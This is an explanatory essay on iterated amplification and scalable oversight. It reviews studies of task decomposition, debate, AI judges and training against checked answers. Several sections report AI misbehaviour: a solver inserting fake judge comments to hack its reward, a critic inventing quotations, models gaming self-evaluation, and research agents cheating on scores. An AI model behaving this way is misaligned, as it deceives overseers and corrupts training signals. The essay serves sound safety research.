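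In one question, people chose the better of two replies to a user who worried that writing for streaming services had changed the art. All three people who worked without help chose the reply that the original user had preferred. Gemini's subtasks were to decide which reply was more empathetic and which was better overall, and Gemini had already filled in the other reply as the answer to both. All three people who saw these subtasks chose that other reply. The split looked like careful analysis, but it mostly restated Gemini's opinion.

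Splitting can also add errors that the model wouldn't make alone. In another question, people had to name a Danish film director whose birth year was a certain number of years after those of a musician and a producer. Gemini could answer this directly, but the interface showed only subtasks and suggested a different starting fact to each of the three people. Each ended up with a different wrong director.

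These comparisons are observational. The researchers ran the conditions in separate studies and can't establish that they assigned people at random, so some of the difference may come from who took part. People also had little to do in many sessions. On questions about different cultures, Gemini had already filled in 96% of the subtasks, and 86.5% of sessions had no blank subtasks. On factual questions, the version of Gemini that helped people couldn't search the web, while the version it was compared with could.

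The most important limit of these results as evidence about amplification is that a model split the tasks. In Christiano and colleagues' proposal, the person splits the task, and so would have to think about what it requires before seeing any suggested answer. The results are therefore stronger evidence against giving people a model's split than against amplification itself.

On the questions set aside for testing, committees with delegation were right 66.5% of the time, compared with 64.9% for Gemini. This 1.6-point gain is some encouragement for supporters of amplification, since their argument requires only small gains. But the gain may not have come from splitting, because each committee also combined the knowledge of three people. The next round could also add less if people become more likely to repeat the model's mistakes.

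### Questions about what a person wants

Splitting has given better results when the person already has the answers. Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, used it to help non-experts describe a website they wanted. The model broke a vague request into a tree of small choices, such as how pages should display information. Users picked or ranked options, and could say they didn't know or didn't care. After each set of choices, the model revised the rest of the tree.

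The researchers scored the resulting specifications by the share of the user's requirements they met. Compared with ordinary conversation, the score rose from 0.50 to 0.67 with GPT-5, from 0.36 to 0.55 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and only from 0.57 to 0.62 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's coding tool reached 0.60 without asking the user anything.

The main test used 37 websites, with a language model playing the user. The setup favoured the method because the researchers had written each user's hidden requirements under five headings, and the tree of questions began with the same five. A real project wouldn't come with a matching outline. Still, the gains fit the part of amplification in which a planner decides which costs and risks are acceptable. Users have less reason to defer to the model about the kind of website they want, because no outside fact can prove them wrong.

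### Confirmation bias in assisted judges

People can defer too much to a model even when nobody splits the task. In experiments reported in *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), people judged answers from a model they knew was usually right, then researched the answers online. Their confidence in the model grew, even when its answer was wrong. According to a preprint of the work, one group had guidance from the model, GPT-4, on how to check its claims, but this gave no overall advantage.

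In their other experiment, 192 people discussed difficult questions with GPT-4, which got 75% of them right. Half the participants first read its arguments for both possible answers. This didn't improve their accuracy overall, but it helped on questions where the model was wrong. Amplification might similarly benefit if the person asked copies for the best case against an answer before accepting it.

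Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a hopeful 2022 result from Bowman and colleagues, in which people who talked to a language model did better than either the people or the model alone. On factual questions, those who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. The participants may have simply answered when they knew the answer and otherwise trusted the model. This strategy improves accuracy while people know things the model doesn't, but stops working as models learn more. The same could be true of the committees that worked with Gemini.

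Recchia and colleagues caution that their results apply to simple methods and are weak evidence about AI-assisted oversight in general. But in amplification, people combine answers from a model that is usually right, and they often can't check those answers. These conditions encourage people to defer to the model.

### An experiment that would settle the matter

None of these experiments had people choose the splits while a model learned from the combined answers over several rounds. A decisive test would have to include all of this and use tasks that experts can score but participants can't do alone. Critics would name in advance the tasks they expect to be hard to split. Detecting deception and answering the graduate science questions would be good candidates.

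The researchers would randomly assign people to work alone, to see the model's answer, or to split the task into questions for copies of the model. They would also have the model work alone with as much computation as the copies used in total, to check whether any gain came from the extra computation rather than the person's split. After each round, they would train the model on the combined answers and repeat the test with the improved model. In some sessions, they would plant a false answer or an argument with a well-hidden flaw among the copies' replies to see whether people noticed.

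The main measure should be accuracy on questions that the model originally got wrong, since overall accuracy can rise while people correct fewer mistakes. The experiment would need to be large. Xu and colleagues estimated that their study had only a 5.4% chance of detecting the small gain they saw from combining people's answers with the model's. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 36% to 42% on the model's mistakes, researchers would need about 1,000 such questions in each group. This is feasible, since the October study had about 1,450 questions that Gemini got wrong.

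A failure after one or two rounds wouldn't refute amplification, because its supporters expect some tasks to need much deeper trees than people can test in an afternoon. The trend across rounds would be more informative. If accuracy on the model's original mistakes kept rising, including on the tasks that critics had named, Wentworth's objection would be much weaker. If accuracy levelled off early on those tasks but kept rising on chains of simple facts, that would be strong evidence that he is right about the problems that matter most.

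## Whether training on the amplified signal preserves what the person wanted

Even if people can split tasks well, amplification runs for many rounds, and by the end the model may be far more capable than the person who started the process. The case that it will still do what that person wanted is an argument by induction. Call a model *aligned* if it tries to do what the person wants, even if it sometimes makes mistakes. Then:

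1. The first model is aligned.
2. If a model is aligned, a person working with copies of it is an aligned overseer.
3. If an overseer is aligned, a model that learns from that overseer is aligned.
4. Therefore the model is aligned after every round.

Iterated amplification is attractive because nobody has to align a powerful system in one step. In each round, the overseer is a person with many copies of the previous model, so the overseer should always be somewhat more capable than the model being trained. But small risks of losing alignment add up over many rounds. If each round had an independent 95% chance of preserving alignment, ten rounds would preserve it with a probability of $0.95^{10}\approx 60\%$.

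The first model is the easiest part, because it can be one that does nothing. If the person consults two copies of the model in each round and training is perfect, the model first learns to answer like one person, then like a team of three, then seven. After $n$ rounds it imitates $2^n-1$ people, or 1,023 after ten rounds. Developers today would more likely start with a language model, which would save many rounds, but they would know less about its goals.

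### How errors accumulate

A large team of model copies has more opportunities to go wrong than a single copy. CeSIA's textbook chapter *Iterated Amplification* gives the example of a model that misbehaves 1% of the time. If the system combines ten of the model's decisions and any bad one spoils the result, it fails 9.6% of the time.

Deeper splits are worse. A person who splits a question into five parts, each part into five, and each of those into five ends up with 125 small questions. If each answer is right 99% of the time and errors are independent, the chance that all of them are right is

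$$0.99^{125}\approx 0.28$$

The person could put each small question to three copies and accept the majority answer. The majority is wrong only if at least two copies are wrong, which happens about 0.03% of the time:

$$3(0.01)^2(0.99)+(0.01)^3\approx 0.0003,\qquad (1-0.0003)^{125}\approx 0.96$$

However, copies of one model have the same parameters, so a question that misleads one copy will often mislead the others. The table shows how much this matters if a single copy is still wrong about 1% of the time.

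| How the team answers each small question | Chance that all 125 answers are right |
|---|---|
| One copy | 28% |
| Three copies vote, and their errors are independent | 96% |
| Three copies vote, and they share half of their errors | 53% |
| Three copies vote, and they share all of their errors | 28% |

These figures assume that every answer matters. In practice, a planner who received an absurd estimate of flood risk might notice and ask again, and some mistakes would not change the conclusion.

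### Reliability and security amplification

Christiano proposed two remedies in 2016. One, *reliability amplification*, is meant to make rare failures rarer. He imagines a model that behaves well with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and otherwise acts as an adversary. Three copies of the model discuss what to do. Each then proposes an action and votes for all the proposals it approves of, and the system picks at random from the proposals with the most votes.

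Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 1%. The chance that two or more copies are adversaries is 0.03%. The chance that exactly one is an adversary is about 3%, and choosing a proposal at random would select the adversary's a third of the time, so the failure rate would still be about 1%. Voting therefore helps only if the other two copies can recognise a good proposal more often than chance.

If they always can, the scheme works like a majority vote. Suppose each round of amplification combines ten such votes and fails if any of them fails. The failure rate after the round is

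$$\varepsilon'=1-\left(1-3\varepsilon^2+2\varepsilon^3\right)^{10}\approx 30\,\varepsilon^2\quad\text{for small }\varepsilon$$

With voting, a failure rate of 1% falls to 0.3% after one round and 0.03% after two, but a rate of 5% rises to 7% and then 13%. Voting can stop errors from accumulating only if they are rare to begin with and training adds few new ones.

Christiano pointed out other limits. If a question has 99 good answers and one bad one, and the copies can't recognise one another's good answers, no vote can reduce the failure rate below 1%. An adversary much more capable than the other copies could also persuade them to agree with it. Discussion also leaves the copies less time to work on the problem.

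Voting doesn't help when an input makes every copy fail. *Security amplification* tries to make such inputs harder to find, and CeSIA describes the goal as making the search exponentially difficult. Christiano proposed showing each copy only a small part of the input. For example, if a model fails whenever it reads a certain phrase, copies could each read one word and pass on what it means. An attacker would then have to get the copies to produce the phrase themselves, which is probably harder than typing it.

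This is less convincing for a misleading argument, because the team must eventually decide whether the argument is sound. The argument might persuade the copies that evaluate it, and also persuade other copies that the evaluation was done properly. Christiano later concluded that showing each copy a small part can't work on its own, though he still found the general approach plausible. The approach would also remove only the weaknesses that the model learned from the person, and training can introduce others. The two remedies partly conflict, because splitting the input more finely takes more calls, and each call can introduce a random error.

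### Good people in a bad system

In *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal* (2018), Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that a team of aligned copies isn't necessarily aligned. Suppose kind and honest people carry out a computer program by hand, each reading and writing a few symbols. If none of them understands the program, their kindness has no effect on what it does. Letting them refuse to write a symbol wouldn't help, because they couldn't tell which symbols were harmful.

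Yudkowsky imagines a team whose members start out knowing only arithmetic and each work for one day, long enough to learn algebra. The team must invent Hessian-free optimisation, a calculus-based way of training neural networks. If it succeeds without any member understanding the method, no member can tell whether the team is using it for good or ill. Writing a relativity textbook in one-day shifts poses the same problem, but this team could be dangerous as well as incompetent.

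Christiano agrees that an aligned team needs more than aligned members. He argues that misalignment comes specifically from processes that search for something other than what people want, so he would start with weak systems that contain no such search and combine them in ways that don't create one. He also agrees that aligned members could create such a search by accident, for example by searching for whatever wins their own approval. He thinks the disagreement is about whether people can split up thinking without losing track of it, and hoped to settle it by experiment.

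Later experiments give some support to Yudkowsky. When GPT-5-mini split up a conversation in which an AI tutor was pushing a malicious link, the subtasks it produced were about weeds and ground cover. Someone could have answered all of them honestly and well without preventing the harm. But a better split could have included a question about the tutor's behaviour.

Yudkowsky also asks what would keep such a system improving. A neural network might play Go a little better if it runs for longer. A developer could train a second network to predict what the first would conclude after 100 steps, let that one run for longer, and repeat the process. AlphaGo is trained on who wins, but these networks aren't, so they can't get past the limits of the first network's judgement. Christiano accepts that amplification can do no better than a person who thinks for as long as they like. He expects that even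 people with little time would eventually reach good enough answers.

### When imitation is nearly perfect

Amplification interests Yudkowsky mainly because an exact imitation of a good person would be as safe as that person. Ordinary training has what he calls the "X-and-only-X" problem. Suppose a developer wants a program that solves Rubik's cubes. It is easy to test whether a program solves them, but much harder to test whether it does nothing else. A program that also used the computer's memory to transmit phone signals would pass every test of cube-solving, but an exact copy of an honest programmer would not write it.

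Real imitations are inexact, and Yudkowsky argues that their safety depends on how they differ from the original. A copy exactly like Christiano except slightly less intelligent would probably still be safe, but one that people merely can't tell apart from him might not be, because it could do any harm that people wouldn't notice.

The average error can also hide a serious danger. Yudkowsky imagines a team that sends a quadrillion messages, a billion of which an adversary could exploit. If a dishonest imitator has a one-in-a-million chance of replacing each of those billion with a harmful message, it sends about 1,000 harmful messages. To catch it, a developer could compare its predictions with what a real person does, but each comparison lowers the odds that this imitator is the honest one by only one part in a million. Lowering those odds by a factor of 1,000 would take about seven million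 comparisons. In Yudkowsky's example, each comparison uses a day of someone's work, so this would require about 19,000 years of human labour.

Yudkowsky also thinks that imitating someone exactly is harder than outperforming them. For example, it is easier to build a Go program that beats a historical master than one whose games a scholar would mistake for the master's. A system that could imitate people exactly might therefore have to be more capable than they are, and developers would first need some other way to make it safe. Language models weaken this point somewhat, because they learned to help with many tasks long before they could imitate a person exactly. But they are also the kind of imitation that worries him, because a model's ability to write like a person doesn't show that it has a person's aims.

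Christiano replies that he never expected to rely on perfect imitation. He thinks far fewer comparisons might be enough, but his main answer is *informed oversight*. The overseer would be more capable than the model and would see some of how it reached its answer, perhaps through a second model that shares its parameters and explains its reasoning. In the Rubik's cube example, the overseer could ask what the code that writes to memory is for. Developers would also look for situations where the model was likely to behave badly, or for proof that it wouldn't. An imperfect imitation might then be less competent but no less well-intentioned.

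Christiano told Yudkowsky that if either kind of check proved impossible, he would be largely convinced that his own approach was doomed. So both of them reject the simple version of the induction, in which a model is aligned because it learned from an aligned overseer's answers. The argument also requires a way to examine what the model has learned, which splitting tasks doesn't automatically provide.

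### A model that learns to please the overseer

Wei Dai objected that a model trained on the amplified overseer's ratings will eventually find a bad answer that scores highly. Dai suspected that early successes with learned rewards came partly from limited computing power, which kept the search too short to find the flaws in those rewards. If so, the same methods could fail as developers train for longer.

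Christiano suggested keeping the model close to an imitation of the overseer, either by penalizing drift or by having the overseer work in a way the model can copy. But he thinks developers have to remove the overseer's weaknesses anyway. Searching many options for the one with the highest rating is so useful that a competitive system will need to do it, and people working with copies will do some searching too. Dai replied that the overseer's own search is probably safer, because an overseer can decide how many options to consider in each case and avoid those likely to exploit a flaw, while reinforcement learning applies limits the designer chose in advance.

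Imitation avoids much of this problem, because the model gains nothing by manipulating the overseer and learns a bad answer only if the overseer gives it. But imitation becomes harder with every round, because the overseer is a whole team and at some point one model will be unable to reproduce everything the team can do. Christiano used his example of a block-stacking robot partly to warn that a model that can copy only an overseer's failures learns to fail. The developer may then have to switch to ratings at the point when the model is most able to exploit them.

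A model can acquire aims of its own even when the signal is sound, because training rewards behaviour regardless of what produces it. A model that gives accurate passenger forecasts may be trying to be accurate, to get its answers accepted, or to achieve some other goal that accurate forecasts currently serve. All three aims earn the same reward as long as they lead to the same answers, so training on the signal can't favour the one the developer intended. They may lead to different answers later, when the model faces a new situation or no longer expects anyone to check. Christiano made a similar point to Yudkowsky, that optimising a system for one thing can produce a system that optimises for another. This is why he wants overseers to look inside the model as well as at its answers.

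### Debate as a defence against judge hacking

The closest current evidence comes from experiments in which a model learns from the verdicts of a weaker AI judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to solve competition mathematics problems. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which didn't change during training. It read each solution and voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct, and the solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour. The researchers had an answer key but used it only to measure the results.

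The solver got better at mathematics at first, but then its accuracy fell while its reward kept rising. It wrote in an authoritative tone, declared problems flawed and inserted comments written as if by the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained these fake comments. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500.

The researchers then added a critic, which was the same model with different instructions. The critic read the solution and argued against it before the judge voted. If the solver's reward was $r$, the critic's was $1-r$, so each gained only at the other's expense.

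| Training signal | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

The critic closed 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the answer key, which is only two percentage points. Accuracy also stayed near its peak instead of falling, which is more useful because developers without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

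The debate worked only after Kenton and colleagues limited the critic to between 50 and 150 words. Without a limit, the critic soon won almost every time by writing at length, which impressed the judge. But the limit also left the critic less room to explain a subtle mistake. Kenton and colleagues think debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge unless something restricts them.

They also weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning before it answered. The critic began to invent quotations and accuse the solver of misreading the problem, which easily swayed the judge. Letting the solver reply restored most of the lost accuracy, although its replies were full of capital letters and accusations. So the debate could still improve the solver's mathematics even when neither side was arguing honestly.

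In another test, the researchers told the solver to give wrong answers. Training overrode the instruction, and the solver ended up about as accurate as usual. This is encouraging evidence that the signal is strong, but an instruction is easier to override than a learned goal.

Two remedies that didn't use a critic made things worse. When the judge compared pairs of solutions, the solver learned to exploit it faster. When the solver had to write its work as short numbered steps, its accuracy peaked lower and fell quickly. Dividing an answer into small pieces evidently isn't enough to protect a judge, though the researchers suspect that the format interfered with the mathematics.

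The judge alone seems to fail in more than one experiment. Google DeepMind's post about the work, also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, reports that a single model trained on an AI judge's rewards learned to exploit the judge in every set-up the team tried. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) also warns that AI judges of mathematics are easy to exploit if developers use them without extra training. Better judges may only make the deception more sophisticated. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), models trained with reasoning judges earned high scores from a stronger judge by producing adversarial outputs, which also scored well on a popular benchmark.

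Debate training can also teach the critic to win with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026) in which this happened even though the solver became more accurate. The starting model could already solve most of the problems, so Wells and colleagues limited how long it could reason. Kenton and colleagues used harder problems and stronger models, and either difference might explain why their debate training worked better. Earlier, *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) had found that judges became 4 percentage points more accurate when models were trained to debate, but not when a model was trained to persuade them without an opponent.

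### When a critic helps the judge

A critic is useful only if it knows something the judge doesn't and the judge checks what it says. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal tested five pairs of models on programming problems and visual logic puzzles in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026). The stronger model in each pair proposed and defended an answer, and the weaker one judged whether the answer was correct. In the debates, a copy of the stronger model also gave its own opinion of the answer.

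The researchers gave equal weight to right and wrong answers when scoring the judges, so a judge couldn't do well by approving everything. They also reviewed a selection of correct verdicts to see how often the judge had checked the answer for itself.

| Stronger model and judge | Change in score with a critic (points) | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
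| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

In the three pairs that improved, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. In the other two, the critic was no better, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead of testing it. Where the critic helped, it mostly stopped the judge from approving wrong answers, which is the most harmful mistake in training. More rounds of argument made no difference.

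This explanation is a reasonable hypothesis, but five pairs are too few to establish it as a rule. A simpler prompt for the first pair halved the improvement to 7.3 points, so the size of the effect also depends on the instructions. Elasky and colleagues didn't train anything on the judges' verdicts, so their results don't show whether a model could learn to exploit them.

### Human judges and panels of copies

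People may benefit more from debate than AI judges do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran experiments with 507 people on ten little-known scientific and technological developments. About half the participants began with a false belief about the topic. After people read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Accuracy didn't improve when people talked to a single AI adviser that argued for one answer.

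Among the AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0% (a change that could be due to chance), and the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Most of the AI judges already had extensive knowledge of the topics, so they had less to gain than the people did. Human judges who are wrong 42% of the time would still provide a very noisy training signal.

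The same study also tested panels of AI judges, which is relevant to reliability amplification. Voting among three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 didn't significantly improve accuracy, and neither did increasing the panel to seven. When three copies had to discuss a question until they agreed, their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. Christiano's scheme needs good copies to recognise good proposals, but in panels of three that didn't have to agree, a copy that alone had the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, while a copy that alone had the wrong answer corrected it only 17.7% of the time.

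Panels of seven judges drawn from five models did better, improving from 58.3% to 64.3% after discussion. Carro and colleagues instructed about half the judges in each panel to hold a false belief, which made agreement on the truth unusually difficult. Still, the results suggest that developers should check an answer with different models where they can, and collect separate votes before discussion.

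### From debate to amplification

Debate and amplification both reduce a large question to smaller ones. Two debaters who disagree about a metro design can narrow the dispute to one assumption about passenger numbers, and a planner working with copies can ask about that assumption separately. But debate rewards a debater for exposing an opponent's mistake and also for inventing one that the judge believes. In amplification, a copy that learns by imitation gets no reward for inventing mistakes or for exposing them, so the person has to think to ask about them.

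The warning about judge hacking therefore applies most directly to amplification with ratings. A model trained to get high ratings from an amplified overseer is in much the same position as DeepMind's solver facing the judge alone. The overseer has help from copies, but they share the model's errors and may not look for flaws in its answer. The planner could ask a copy for objections, but Elasky and colleagues' results suggest that this works only if the copy is better than the planner at spotting mistakes and the planner checks the copy's objections.

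Training a copy to give good objections is itself difficult. When Kenton and colleagues used the answer key to reward a critic for convincing the judge of the truth, the critic improved only slowly, although it could learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones. If developers instead reward objections that the planner finds convincing, the copy may learn to exaggerate. The planner would then rely on that copy in the next round, so the copy's exaggerations could influence the signal that trains its successor. The judges in these experiments never changed, which prevented this kind of feedback but also the main promised benefit of amplification, an overseer who improves along with the model.

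## Whether amplification can compete with training on measurable outcomes

Even if people can split hard tasks, and training on the combined answers preserves what they want, developers may still prefer a method that produces more capable systems for less money. Christiano therefore requires a safe method to match the best AI anyone could build by any means. In *Desiderata for AI alignment*, he notes that a developer can easily avoid building an unsafe AI by building a spreadsheet instead, but that it is hard to avoid one without giving up much usefulness.

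Ideally, a safe method would need little extra data or computation and no special engineering for each task, and it would work with whatever training techniques turn out to be best. Christiano allows some extra cost if its share shrinks. If the best system of any kind costs $C$ and the safe version costs $E$ more, he wants

$$\frac{E}{C}\to 0$$

as systems become more powerful. A method that adds 20% to the cost of today's systems and 2% to the cost of much stronger ones would be on course. One that doubles the cost at every scale would not. In the 2018 experiments, amplification took about twice as much computation per question as supervised learning, although the finished model cost no more to run.

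One of Christiano's reasons for the requirement is competition between developers. If safe systems are less efficient, the developers who accept the greatest risk of catastrophe will by default build the most efficient ones. A government could force its own companies to be careful, but the country might then fall behind a less careful rival. Avoiding that would take an international agreement, which becomes harder to reach the more efficiency safety requires giving up. Christiano's other reason is that it is easy to be too optimistic about the future. People can see that a method which rules out a useful technique isn't fully competitive, but they can't easily tell how large the gap will become.

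He accepts that society will tolerate some loss of competitiveness for safety, and has said that aligned systems which fall short of this standard might still help people in important ways. So a modest gap wouldn't make amplification useless, but competing developers probably wouldn't use it if the gap were large.

### Training on checked answers

In 2018, one rival Christiano had in mind was a planning system like AlphaZero that searched for actions people would rate highly. Language models trained on problems whose answers a computer can check have since emerged as a more important rival.

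The Chinese company Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University describe one version in *GLM-4.5* (2025). For each problem $x$, the model makes $K$ attempts, $y_1$ to $y_K$. Each attempt earns a reward $r$, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Training makes attempt $i$ more or less likely according to how far its reward is above or below the average:

$$r(x,y_i)-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}r(x,y_j)$$

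If two of eight attempts are right, the average is 0.25. Each correct attempt then scores 0.75 and each wrong one −0.25, so the model shifts towards whatever led to the right answer. If all eight fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. In one experiment, the developers kept a smaller model improving by switching to problems that it failed in all eight attempts but solved at least once in 512. They took these problems only from a pool with verified answers.

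Mathematics suits training on measurable outcomes especially well, because when a program can check an answer, nobody has to judge whether the argument for it sounds convincing. GLM-4.5 scored 91% on problems from a 2024 mathematics competition.

Amplification has little to offer on tasks with measurable outcomes, because a system limited to what a person and copies of the model can work out will probably fall behind one that can search freely. Amplification is more likely to be useful on tasks without a checker, but models trained against a checker have an advantage there too, because some of their skills carry over. GLM-4.5's developers found that training on web searches and software problems also improved the model's general use of tools. A developer could start amplification from such a model, which would close much of the gap in ability, but the model would keep any bad habits it learned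 while training against the checker.

### Self-training with an external objective

Developers now often alternate between improving a model through a compute-intensive process and training it to reproduce the results. To prepare GLM-4.5 for long tasks such as web research, its developers first taught a model the basics from examples, then used reinforcement learning until progress slowed. They then trained a better starting model on the improved model's responses instead of the original examples, and resumed reinforcement learning on harder tasks. They also trained separate expert models for reasoning, agent work and conversation, and distilled them into one model using millions of examples. Where a question had an objective answer, they checked the expert model's response before using it.

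This supports the distillation half of the 2018 proposal. A model can learn from the output of a slow process and become a better starting point for the next round. But correct answers and passed tests drove the improvement, as winning games does in AlphaGo Zero's expert iteration, and no person broke questions into subquestions.

Some researchers have begun to train the splitting step as well. In *Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to break mathematics problems into subquestions. A second model attempted each problem several times with the subquestions as hints. The first model was rewarded if at least one attempt reached the known answer and the subquestions were in the right format. The researchers then used the subquestions to help train a third model, but only on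 problems it usually got wrong. This model learned to produce the successful solutions without seeing the hints.

The table gives one model's average score on eight sets of mathematics problems.

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| No further training | 20.9% |
| Copying another model's solutions | 18.3% |
| Copying those solutions with subquestions added | 17.7% |
| Reinforcement learning on checked answers | 23.4% |
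| The same, with twice as many attempts per problem | 23.2% |
| Reinforcement learning with subquestions for hard problems | 26.5% |

Doubling the number of attempts didn't help, so extra practice alone doesn't explain the gain from subquestions. Teaching the model to write out the subquestions didn't help either. The subquestions were useful because they led the model to solutions it could then learn.

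Unlike a planner's splits, these usually had only two subquestions, which worked more as hints than as separate tasks. One problem gave the number of students in each of two clubs and in neither, and asked how many were in both. The subquestions were about how to apply set theory and how to set up equations. In another version, the researchers dropped the format rule and rewarded success on a single attempt, and the model stopped splitting the problem and wrote out the whole solution. Checking against known answers can show whether a hint works, but it doesn't ensure that the hint divides the problem into parts a person could judge.

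An external reward can also keep a model's judgement of its own work in check. Terzolo, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Decomposed Subtasks*, describe two attempts at a simulated science experiment that both earn a reward of 0.4. In one, the agent fails to collect all the materials. In the other, it collects them but misreads the results. Ordinary reinforcement learning treats both attempts alike. Terzolo and colleagues gave the agent a fixed list of subtasks and had it grade itself from 1 to 5 on each. If an attempt earns $R$ and the grade for subtask $k$ is $g_k$, that subtask's share of the reward is

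$$R\,\frac{g_k-1}{\sum_j (g_j-1)}$$

With a reward of 0.4 and grades of 4 for collecting and 2 for interpreting, the shares are 0.3 and 0.1. The shares always add up to $R$, so the agent can't increase its total reward by grading itself generously.

This method raised scores by 11.5 points on science tasks and 9.8 points in a navigation game, compared with ordinary reinforcement learning. The agent could also reflect on its failures and try again, which may account for part of the gain. The method produced no clear gain on factual questions or long research reports, where the agent's performance varied less between subtasks.

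This work and Shin and colleagues' experiments on composed answers make it more plausible that models can learn from splitting problems into parts. But in each case researchers could use a known answer or a simulated environment to measure whether the splits had helped, while Christiano's claim is about tasks where nobody has such a measure.

### When a model grades the answers

Developers who have no checker can use a model's opinion as the reward. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, had a model solve a problem and then asked an evaluator, "Is the answer correct?" The reward was the logarithm of the probability that the evaluator would reply "Yes". A probability of 90% gives a reward of −0.11, and 50% gives −0.69. With several evaluators and several questions, the reward is

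$$\sum_{j,k} v_j\,w_k\log p_{j,k}$$

Here evaluator $j$ gives the desired reply to question $k$ with probability $p_{j,k}$, and the developer chooses the weights $v_j$ and $w_k$.

In the main experiment, the model evaluated its own work. Its accuracy on school mathematics problems rose from about 30% to more than 90%, nearly as high as with training on the correct answers. This is encouraging for amplification, which also relies on a model's help in judging its successor. But with much longer training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The model repeated its final answer many times, or wrote that "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". Averaging evaluations from four different models didn't prevent the collapse.

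When the researchers showed the evaluator the correct answer to 1% of the problems, accuracy fell only slightly. If this carried over to harder tasks, experts might need to answer only 100 questions out of 10,000. However, the checked problems were of the same kind as the rest. A city can't look up the right answer for 1% of its transit designs, and checked answers in mathematics might not keep an evaluator reliable about transport.

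An evaluator can also reward qualities that an answer key doesn't measure. Rentschler and Roberts trained models on problems that came with the correct answer, then tested them on problems that came with a random answer. Models rewarded for correct answers had learned to justify whatever answer they were given. A model rewarded instead for reasoning that led logically from the question to the answer resisted the false answers and got more than 80% of the problems right.

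Developers also use *rubrics*, lists of criteria for scoring an answer. A rubric for a transit report might include estimating costs, citing sources and considering flooding. For general requests, GLM-4.5's developers combined scores from a reward model trained on human preferences with scores from an AI judge that followed rubrics. To teach the model to follow complex instructions, they combined fixed rules, a reward model and an AI critic. They saw no clear evidence of reward hacking in about 1,000 training steps, though longer training might produce it.

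A rubric is a simple form of decomposition, since it splits one judgement into several. But its author usually chooses the criteria in advance, whereas a planner using amplification could ask about a weakness in one particular design. Rubrics take little work and fit easily into ordinary training, so amplification would have to give clearly better judgements to justify the extra work. Even then, a model trained on those judgements might learn to exploit them, and a critic like the one in Kenton and colleagues' debates might reduce this problem but not eliminate it.

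### Fixing measured failures and judging research

Two August 2026 studies by researchers at Anthropic and its fellows programme suggest how much automated researchers depend on having something to measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for ways to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small models, including deception and flattery. Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, tried each for about 30 minutes on one processor and saw its scores on three to five tests.

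For each test, the researchers measured how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect score a method closed:

$$\frac{\text{score}-\text{baseline}}{1-\text{baseline}}$$

A method that raised a score from 60% to 80% closed half the gap to 100%. The researchers combined the test results with a geometric mean, so a method that failed to improve any one of them scored zero overall. They also rejected methods that significantly reduced a model's general abilities. For each of the ten problems, the agents' top method also improved the model on a further test that the agents had never seen.

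Twenty-eight experienced researchers spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the problems. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favours the agents, because the human researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Cheating was also found in 39 of the agents' 1,601 methods. Most of these cases involved resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a lucky score.

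In another test, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on an automated audit of its behaviour, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This is close to supporters' goal for amplification, that one model help align a stronger successor. But the audit supplied the feedback signal, and Chen, Wen and Kirchner caution that their results may not extend to research that is hard to evaluate.

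Models do much worse at judging such research. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. The researchers discussed their disagreements before settling on final scores, and the test included only preferences they reported as strong. Anthropic's Fable 5 agreed with them on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for human experts and 50% for guessing. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about ten percentage points, so Fable 5 may be little better than guessing.

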